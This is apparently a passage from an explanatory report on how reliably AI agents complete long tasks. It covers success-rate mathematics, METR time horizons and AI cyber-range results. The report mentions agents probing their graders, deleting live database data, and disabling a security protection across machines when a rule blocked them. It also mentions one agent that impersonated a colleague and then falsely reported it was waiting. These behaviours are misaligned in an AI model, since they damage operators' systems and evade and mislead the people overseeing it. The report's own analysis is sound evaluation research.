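Grok 4.5 did worse at setting up a new storage system than its overall score suggests. But three attempts at one task are too few to rank the models. All the Claude models also ran in Claude Code while the others used different harnesses, so it's unclear whether the models or the harnesses caused the difference in results.

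Gao and colleagues also measured risk by using a language model to look for dangerous commands after the runs, in seven categories such as deleting files, disrupting the network and bypassing protections. They report 27 flagged commands out of 16,511, but the logs are incomplete and they don't have a full record of which commands the model reviewed and cleared. Of the flags, 22 were for agents looking into how the test graded them. Three were for deleting files, including live data in a database that the agent was supposed to repair.

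The other two came from the Ceph task, where agents switched off a security protection across the machines because one of its rules blocked them. One of those agents was Claude Opus 4.8, the only agent with a perfect score on the task. Other agents dealt with the same rule more narrowly, so the broad change wasn't necessary. A deployment can therefore get a perfect score even when the verifier checks for restarts and leftovers and most administrators would want to redo the work.

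### Building and watching real projects

*DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on work done before and after a system goes live, using real software projects in Java and Go. The 54 build tasks include fixing failed builds and moving a project from one build tool to another. In the monitoring tasks, the agent watches a running program without seeing its code and has to say what is wrong, if anything. For example, a memory leak shows up only as memory use that keeps growing.

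The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, completed 51.85 percent of the build tasks and 20.56 percent of the monitoring tasks. Both the model and the scores date from 2025. Of the monitoring failures, 37 percent involved a poor method, such as measuring memory use once when detecting growth required repeated measurements. In another 26 percent, the agent answered before investigating properly.

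Tang and colleagues also joined four stages into chains: fix the build, find the fault in the running program, correct the code and write a test that would catch the fault if it came back. They report results for 14 chains and two models, or 28 runs:

| Stage | Runs that passed it |
|---|---|
| Build | 19 |
| Monitoring | 8 |
| Code fix | 4 |
| Test | 3 |
| All four | 0 |

They conclude that agents can't carry information from one stage to the next. That may be true, but the fact that no run passed all four stages doesn't show it. If the stages were independent, multiplying these pass rates would predict that about 0.3 percent of runs pass all four, which is less than one success in 28 runs. Agents with pass rates this low would almost certainly have completed no chains, however well they carried information forward.

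Agents sometimes succeeded at a later stage after getting an earlier one wrong. In three of the four runs with a successful code fix, the agent had named the wrong fault during monitoring. Tang and colleagues explain that different performance faults can look similar in the code, so an agent with the wrong diagnosis can still fix the right code.

### Whether skill at single steps predicts success on the chain

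An agent that often fails at one necessary step will usually fail at the whole chain of steps. Even an agent that is good at every step may fail, because small failure rates add up, as they did in Ding and colleagues' four stages. Agents may also do worse at a step when it is part of a longer job.

The clearest evidence for this comes from Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*. They asked agents to write software for seven stages of an analysis of how flies walk, first separately and then as one job. Agents that reliably completed certain stages separately often failed at the same stages in the full job. The verifier graded three of these stages on independent data, so earlier mistakes couldn't have affected those results. The agents probably gave each stage less attention when following seven sets of instructions.

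*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joined ordinary desktop tasks into 347 chains of two to four tasks each. The best of four models completed 31 percent of the chains. Three of the models did better when given the tasks one at a time, with the same total number of steps, which also suggests that keeping several goals in mind is part of the difficulty. However, the one-at-a-time version graded each task as soon as it ended, so it didn't penalise an agent for later undoing its own work.

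Older models showed the same pattern. *RepliBench*, a safety evaluation from April 2025, found that models could do many of the separate tasks involved in running copies of themselves but struggled to set up robust, lasting deployments. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, similarly concludes that in tool use and planning, agents that get most individual steps right frequently fail the whole task.

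An agent can also recover from earlier mistakes in a chain, which multiplying the pass rates leaves out. If the restart in step 5 reveals the missing disk, the agent can go back and fix step 1. It has to run that check first, and sometimes a short reminder may be enough to get it to do so. In one case in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max had to set up a web server. In the ordinary harness, it stopped after writing a plan. In another run, the harness added a reminder that the agent had edited files since it last ran anything, and the agent started the server, requested its pages and read the log. One pair of runs can't show that the reminder caused the difference, but it would be easy to test on a full deployment, along with a reminder to restart the machine.

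## How success over many steps is estimated

The simplest way to estimate an agent's chance of finishing a long task is to multiply its chances of getting each step right. This assumes that every step is necessary, that the agent can't correct a mistake, and that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the others. None of these assumptions holds for real agents, but the calculation is a useful starting point because it shows how quickly small failure rates compound.

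### Steps that succeed or fail independently

If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N steps succeed is:

success = p^N

An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right has a 98.0 percent chance (0.99 × 0.99) of getting two in a row right. Its chance of getting 69 in a row right is just below one half.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Falls below half at |
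|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 693 steps |

The per-step success rates in the last two rows differ by less than one percentage point, which would be hard to detect by testing single steps. Over a task of 100 steps, that difference is enough to turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

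Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested the formula on nine models and four kinds of artificial task. In one of them, the agent follows a hidden chain of points and must inspect each point to find the next. The formula fitted better than a straight line or a sudden cut-off in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

The formula can still be badly wrong. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87 percent of the eight-step chains, so the formula predicts 0.87 × 0.87 = 76 percent for sixteen-step chains, but the model completed only 13 percent of them. Mittal's projections for other benchmarks are also unreliable. They give 42 percent for eight-step tasks, based on an average success rate of 0.61 per step, but 0.61^8 is only 2 percent.

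### What recovery changes

Suppose the agent still makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps but immediately notices and corrects half of them. Its effective success rate per step rises to 99.5 percent. It completes 71 percent of 69-step tasks instead of 50 percent, and its chance of completing a task stays above 50 percent for tasks of up to 138 steps.

An agent can also recover later. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step while on course, and a 10 percent chance of getting back on course at each step while off it. As the task gets longer, its success rate levels off near 91 percent (10/11), because an agent that is on course that often goes wrong about as often as it recovers, while the simple formula's estimate keeps falling towards zero.

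This works only if the agent can undo its mistakes. If one mistake in ten does permanent damage, such as deleting a database, the agent has a 0.1 percent chance of ruining the task at each step. The chance of ruining it at some point rises to about 7 percent over 69 steps and 50 percent over 693.

Good measurements of recovery are scarce. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The typical error entered 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the agents later saw evidence contradicting the error, but in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool detected a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

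In one example of the problem, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

These figures can't be used to calculate a recovery rate, because they cover only failed runs, and a run in which the agent recovered would probably have succeeded. They suggest that returning the agent to a saved state would often not be enough. Wang, Wen and colleagues judge that this would have rescued 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

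Failed attempts at recovery also make it harder to choose N. A task that requires 20 operations can take 80 if the agent keeps failing and trying again. Because a long run can be a result of mistakes as well as a cause of them, N should be the number of steps the task requires rather than the number the agent took.

### When mistakes depend on each other

Mistakes often have a common cause. An agent that misunderstands how a shop's services are connected will probably make several mistakes, while one that understands the connections may make none.

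Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in half of its runs and gets 98 percent of steps right in the other half. It averages 99 percent per step and completes 62 percent of 69-step tasks and 51 percent of 200-step tasks. If its mistakes were independent at the same average rate, it would complete 50 percent of the 69-step tasks and 13 percent of the 200-step tasks. Because a single mistake fails the task, the agent completes more tasks when its mistakes are concentrated in fewer runs.

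Dependence does harm when the cause of a mistake also makes the check miss it. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10 percent of steps and then runs a check that misses one mistake in ten. If the two are independent, 1 percent of steps go wrong unnoticed, and the agent's chance of success again drops below half at step 69. Now suppose half of the mistakes come from a false belief that the check also relies on, so it always misses them. The check then misses 55 percent of all mistakes, so 5.5 percent of steps go wrong unnoticed and the agent's chance of success drops below half at step 13. The investment task described earlier had this weakness, because its last stage checked the portfolios against an incomplete list of rules.

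### At least one success or success every time

An operator who can try a repair several times on a copy of the system needs only one attempt to work. An operator who gives the agent the same job every night needs it to work every time. Researchers use a different measure for each:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.
- pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed.

If each run has an independent 60 percent chance of success, three runs all fail 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4 percent of the time, so pass@3, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 93.6 percent. All three succeed 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6 percent of the time, which is pass^3. The same agent could therefore score 94 percent in a report that uses pass@3 and 22 percent in one that uses pass^3.

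Researchers have to estimate both from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs on a task succeeded, these estimators are right on average:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose a group of k runs from n. The first formula is 1 minus the share of these groups that contain only failures. The second is the share that contain only successes. With 6 successes in 10 runs, there are 120 possible groups of three, of which 4 contain only failures and 20 contain only successes. The estimates are 1 − 4/120 = 96.7 percent for pass@3 and 20/120 = 16.7 percent for pass^3.

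Raising the observed success rate to the power k is simpler, but on average it overestimates pass^k. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of one half, so its true pass^2 is 25 percent, and researchers run it twice. A quarter of the time they see two successes and calculate 100 percent. Half of the time they see one success and calculate 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent. The rest of the time they see no successes and calculate zero. These answers average 37.5 percent. The estimator above gives 100 percent after two successes and zero otherwise, which averages to the correct 25 percent.

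### What an average success rate leaves out

Researchers have to apply these formulas to each task separately and then average the results, because an agent's chances usually differ from task to task. The three agents in this table have the same average success rate:

| Chance of success on each task | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 60% | 93.6% | 21.6% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 20% on the rest | 60% | 74.4% | 50.4% |
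| 100% on 60% of tasks, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

For the second agent, pass^3 is 0.504, the average of 1 and 0.008 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). This agent would be much more useful to a company than the first, because the company could learn which half of the tasks to give it. Retrying would help the first agent a lot but would not help the third.

Real agents rarely succeed equally often on every task. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results for GPT-4o, an old model, on customer-service tasks for a shop. The model succeeded in 61 percent of single runs, and in all eight runs on 25 percent of tasks. (The paper labels the second figure "pass@8", but the correct term is pass^8.) If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all eight runs on only 2 percent of tasks. GPT-6 Astra's results in Incident-Arena were similarly uneven.

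How much an agent's success falls as tasks get longer also depends on the kind of work. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks that take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours, and gave partial credit for completed parts of each task. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person hours of reading may need few extra steps from an agent.

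### How METR fits a time horizon

Counting steps doesn't work well across different kinds of task, because one agent may do in a single command what another does in ten. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR explains how it calculates this figure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

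1. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

2. It runs the agent six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, since cheating can spoil the whole estimate.

3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time t:

success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

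4. It reads the horizons from the curve. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR's first estimates for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These two points imply a β of about 0.81, and the rest of the curve follows:

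| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The 80 percent horizon is much shorter than the 50 percent horizon because the chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer. Raising GPT-5's chance of success from 50 to 80 percent meant shortening the task by more than four-fifths. On the same curve, the horizon for 99 percent success would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

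The two hours in a two-hour horizon is the time people take to do the tasks, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an engineer who knows a company's systems would often be faster.

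Horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update, enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent to 214 minutes. The estimates for two older versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent.

The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The trend in METR's figures is therefore more dependable than any single horizon.

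Even on METR's scale, making a task ten times as long doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. For a model, the increase in difficulty from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much smaller than the increase from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

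### Why the test ran out of long tasks

To place the middle of the curve, METR needs tasks the agent usually completes and tasks it usually fails. By early 2026, the strongest models were completing some of METR's hardest tasks. The set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) against taking the specific number literally. Joel Becker, also of METR, said in Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*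 (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones.

In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding longer tasks would fix this, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could spare a month.

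METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. In one open-ended task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

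*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons, the lengths of the tasks models can finish, are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is well beyond the range the earlier tasks could measure. The result covers tasks with a checkable answer, and horizons this long depend partly on estimates of how long people would take.

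### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

Researchers disagree about how the hazard, meaning the chance of failing at each moment given success so far, changes during a long task. If an agent gets through the first hour, its risk in the second hour could be the same, lower or higher.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that the hazard is constant. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If it completed half of the two-hour tasks, it would complete a quarter of the four-hour tasks and an eighth of the six-hour tasks. This is the formula p^N with minutes in place of steps. It fitted METR's first data well.

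A constant hazard fits the GPT-5 figures less well. With a half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes, it predicts an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes, but METR estimated 25 minutes. At eight hours, it predicts a 9 percent chance of success, while METR's curve gives 26 percent. GPT-5 therefore did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant hazard predicts. Patterns like this led Ord to conclude in 2026 that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes both positions.

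Mittal argues that the hazard rises, citing a fall in average accuracy per step from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third. But a constant hazard could also produce a decline, because agents in those tests rarely recovered from an error, so the later steps include many runs that had already gone wrong. For example, if an agent has a constant 3 percent chance of going wrong at each of 30 steps and never recovers, its average accuracy is 85 percent over the first ten steps and 46 percent over the last ten. To show a rising hazard, Mittal would have to measure accuracy at each step using only the runs that were still correct before it.

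The evidence for a declining hazard has a similar weakness, because METR's long tasks are different tasks from its short ones. Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are easy, with a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 30 percent chance. The agent completes these shares:

| Length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% |
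| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% |
| 3 hours | 72.9% | 2.7% | 37.8% |

The agent's average failure rate falls from 40 percent in the first hour to 25 percent in the second and 16 percent in the third, even though the hazard is constant in every task. The average falls because most attempts at hard tasks fail early, so a growing share of the remaining attempts are at easy tasks.

### What the data can decide

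Zhao proves that a curve of success against task length can never rule out a rising hazard, however precisely researchers measure the curve. If β is below 1, a constant, falling or rising hazard within tasks could have produced the same curve. As a quick test, β is at most 1 whenever the ratio of the 80 percent horizon to the 50 percent horizon is no more than a quarter. GPT-5's ratio was 18 percent, so its curve is consistent with all three kinds of hazard.

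Running the agent repeatedly on the same tasks provides the missing information. Zhao describes the hazard by a number k, which is 1 if the hazard is constant, lower if it falls and higher if it rises. In this model, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. The table shows what this means for a curve with a β of 0.8, at the length where half of single runs succeed:

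| Hazard within a task | k | Both of two runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 43% |

A rising hazard, meaning a chance of failure that grows with each step, would make success drop steeply as tasks got longer. If measured success falls only gradually despite a rising hazard, the tasks must differ a lot in difficulty, and two runs of the same task will usually have the same result.

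METR's runs often agree with each other. Zhao found no evidence of a declining hazard in them. Comparing runs from different batches pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data and three of the five in its newer data. But when he used only the newer tasks with measured human times, the results were compatible with a constant hazard for all ten of the strongest models.

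These estimates all assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which such data usually can't test. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with arithmetic. The model Qwen3-8B started with a number and carried out a list of multiplications and additions. The list had either 24 steps or the same 24 followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task and in 573 of 800 when the task continued. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on its first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

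Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. Qwen3-8B also did worse when it received the long lists but had to report only the first 24 results. This resembles what Horstmann and colleagues saw in the neuroscience pipeline, where agents failed at stages they could complete separately.

A program checked every step of the arithmetic runs, so they also allow the hazard to be tested directly. In some tasks the hazard was higher in the second half, a finding that doesn't depend on comparing tasks of different lengths. This is the best evidence for a rising hazard in these studies, but it comes from two small open models doing arithmetic without tools, so it may not hold for an agent repairing a cluster.

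When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result after step 24 and asked for the rest as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. An operator could try the same in a deployment by verifying each stage and starting the next in a fresh conversation. But the new conversation has to include what the agent needs. In Mittal's tests, success fell faster as tasks got longer when the harness kept only part of the conversation and a summary of the current state.

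The dispute matters most to people who need high reliability. For GPT-5, a constant hazard would put the 99 percent horizon at about two minutes, four times the estimate from METR's curve, even though both have the same 50 percent horizon. To settle the dispute, benchmark developers would have to record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, and include short and long versions of some tasks, with both versions starting identically.

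### What a few runs can prove

An agent that succeeds in twelve out of twelve runs, as in the Zero Energy result that the next section covers, may still have a true success rate well below 100 percent. The usual two-sided 95 percent confidence interval extends down to 73.5 percent, because an agent with that rate would succeed twelve times in a row 2.5 percent of the time (0.735^12 ≈ 0.025). Such an agent would complete its next three runs only 40 percent of the time.

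The lower end after n successes in n runs is 0.025^(1/n):

| Successes without a failure | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 29.2% |
| 5 | 47.8% |
| 12 | 73.5% |
| 30 | 88.4% |
| 100 | 96.4% |
| 368 | 99.0% |

Even 100 successful runs in a row can't establish that an agent is 99 percent reliable. Nine successes in 12 runs are compatible with any true success rate from 43 to 95 percent, and 12 failures in a row are compatible with a rate of up to 26.5 percent.

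These intervals assume that the runs are independent and that the agent's future tasks will be of the same kind. Twelve runs on one system measure the agent's reliability on that system and may be only weak evidence of its reliability on another.

Researchers who can do only 100 runs therefore have to choose between more tasks and more runs per task. For the agent that always succeeds on half of all tasks and has a 20 percent chance on the rest, running it once on each of 100 randomly chosen tasks gives an estimate of its average success rate that is typically off by about 5 percentage points. If they instead run it ten times on each of ten randomly chosen tasks, the typical error is about 13 points, because they may happen to choose seven easy tasks and three hard ones. However, only the second design would show them that the agent always succeeds on some tasks and usually fails on others.

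## Whether results on simulated networks hold on real ones

Some agents now succeed in every run on a simulated company network with good security. Real networks are larger and messier and have people working on them, so it isn't clear how far these results apply. Most of the evidence comes from security tests, in which an agent tries to break into a network. This evidence also matters to operators who use agents for repair or deployment, because those agents also have to explore unfamiliar machines and complete long series of steps.

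### What a cyber range measures

A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for security exercises and tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, describes the usual design. Experts build a network with deliberate weaknesses and arrange these weaknesses into a sequence of steps, starting where an attacker first gets access. Testers count how many steps the agent completes.

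Earlier tests mostly used capture-the-flag challenges, separate puzzles in which the agent exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and rarely included defensive monitoring.

Skill at puzzles doesn't guarantee success on a range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level puzzles but completed a range in only three of ten runs. Models with downloadable weights also lag further behind on ranges than on narrow tests. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports AISI's finding that, on 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2 came closest to a model released 4.3 months before it. On a range, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it.

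That range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network with about 20 hosts in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. In the main tests, each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

The number of completed steps is a rough measure of progress. TechInformed points out that the steps are checkpoints rather than equal units of work, and that later ones require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. If an expert needs five hours for the first 16 of 32 steps and 15 hours for the rest, an agent that stops after step 16 has completed half the steps but only a quarter of the work.

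An average also combines finished and unfinished runs. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps in ten runs. Its three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven stopped after about 18 steps on average. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a 30 percent chance of finishing would imply a 96.3 percent success rate per step, and failed runs would stop after about 12 steps on average. The actual failed runs got further, which is consistent with later steps being harder, but seven runs are too few to be sure.

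If an agent gets stuck on one difficult step, the test may also not measure its ability at later steps. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers. The result therefore doesn't show how well it would have handled the industrial equipment.

### The results from April to December 2026

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the number of complete runs and also completed Cooling Tower.

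In July, UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It completed The Last Ones once in ten runs. This shows that the model can complete the whole sequence, but with so few runs, its true success rate could be anywhere up to about 45 percent. The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. Moonshot has since released the model's weights, so other organisations can run it on their own computers.

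On December 1, AISI published results for a much harder range called Zero Energy. These are the main results so far:

| Range | Model | Complete runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 of 32 |
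| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | – |

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The agents were told to gain administrative control of the research department's systems and received no further guidance. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the simulation has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the goal.

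The range took five months to build, and the first models to solve it did so the first time AISI tested them. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

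Both Astra models had perfect scores, so these times and costs are the best available way to compare them. The scores don't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding, because a model that almost succeeds and one that makes no progress both score zero. GPT-6 Astra's score leaves out runs that didn't finish, so it could overstate the model's reliability if those runs were going badly.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models that solved the range formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The agents that ignored planted solutions were much weaker models, so the strongest ones may act less on habit and be a good deal better at changing a plan in response to what they find.

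### How realistic Zero Energy was

In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and warns that the results therefore don't reflect how the models perform in public use. The results are a better guide to what someone could do with a model of similar ability that had no effective safeguards.

The network's security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts. AISI also had to turn off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Zorz lists these among the limits AISI acknowledges.

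AISI also misconfigured a router in the range, which let the agents reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. The twelve complete runs are therefore good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra could get from that unintended position to the goal, but weaker evidence that it could have broken in from outside. The error can't have made the range easy for every model, because GPT-5.6 Sol still failed.

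### Why a range may be too easy

The strongest reason to doubt these results is that The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an agent doesn't need to avoid detection. On a real network, a security team that was monitoring activity would have plenty of time to notice something during a 15-hour attack.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares attacks on the same networks with and without AI agents defending them. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 percent when an automated defender was responding. That range is very wide, and Alias Robotics has an interest in finding a large effect because it builds such defenders. Still, active defence very likely makes some difference.

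Some evidence also suggests that agents are improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at other parts of an attack. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 100 percent of the tasks on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involved evading defences, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51 percent. Irregular also found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. Zero Energy doesn't contradict this finding because, although it was well protected, it lacked some protections and had a router error.

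Another objection is that agents may succeed only because experts have planted something for them to find. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test of nine models by the consulting firm Booz Allen. All nine scored close to the maximum on a planted flaw but zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library.

The Zero Energy results weaken that objection, because the agents found routes that AISI hadn't planted. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges and web applications, also reports that agents found weaknesses that weren't part of the benchmark. A planted route still makes a test easier, because it guarantees that there is something to find.

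Conde and Mendes (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, raise a related problem. A test with a single predefined goal shows whether an agent can reach that goal, but gives limited guidance on which agent would find the most weaknesses in a real system. They propose scoring agents on all the valid weaknesses they find over repeated runs. (Conde works for Ethiack, which publishes the test materials.)

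### Why a real network may be easier

Ranges can also understate what agents can do. AISI stopped each run on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, but Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, and an attacker could pay for more tokens. AISI expects that a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the Zero Energy results too. It didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

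Attackers also don't need a reliable agent. If an agent has a one in ten chance of getting into each of ten weakly defended networks, and those chances are independent, it has a 65 percent chance of getting into at least one. That may be enough for a criminal who doesn't care which company they attack.

An agent may not have to complete the whole sequence alone. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model saving time and money by building on the progress another model had made in an earlier attack on the same system. A company that removes an intruder without fixing all the damage could therefore be easier to attack the second time.

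Zero Energy was also tidier than most company networks, with no real users and no forgotten old systems. A large company may have better security overall but still have one neglected server that gives an attacker a way in. Zero Energy had no cloud services either, which most organisations rely on and which could make an attack harder or easier.

Recent attacks suggest that many organisations are closer to The Last Ones than to Zero Energy. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that the number of attacks had not risen to match the record number of software fixes. By November, the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). None of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks were new.

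These reports show that agents can contribute to successful attacks on real organisations, often with cheap models, but not how often agents succeed, because nobody counts all the failed attempts. Results on a range like The Last Ones probably don't exaggerate the danger much for a poorly protected network that nobody is watching. There is too little evidence to predict a success rate against a network with an alert security team.

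### Ten professionals and seven agents on a live network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of agents with people in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They recruited ten security professionals to look for weaknesses in a university's live network of about 8,000 hosts, with the university's permission. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work. The researchers gave the same job to several existing agents and to ARTEMIS, a harness they had designed for it.

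ARTEMIS divides the work among several copies of a model. A supervisor starts other agents to follow up leads, and a separate part of the harness checks each finding before submitting it. The researchers tested one version that used only GPT-5 and another that used a mixture of models.

Each finding earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for technical difficulty. A participant who confirmed a weakness but didn't demonstrate its effect got fewer points for difficulty. The table shows some of the results:

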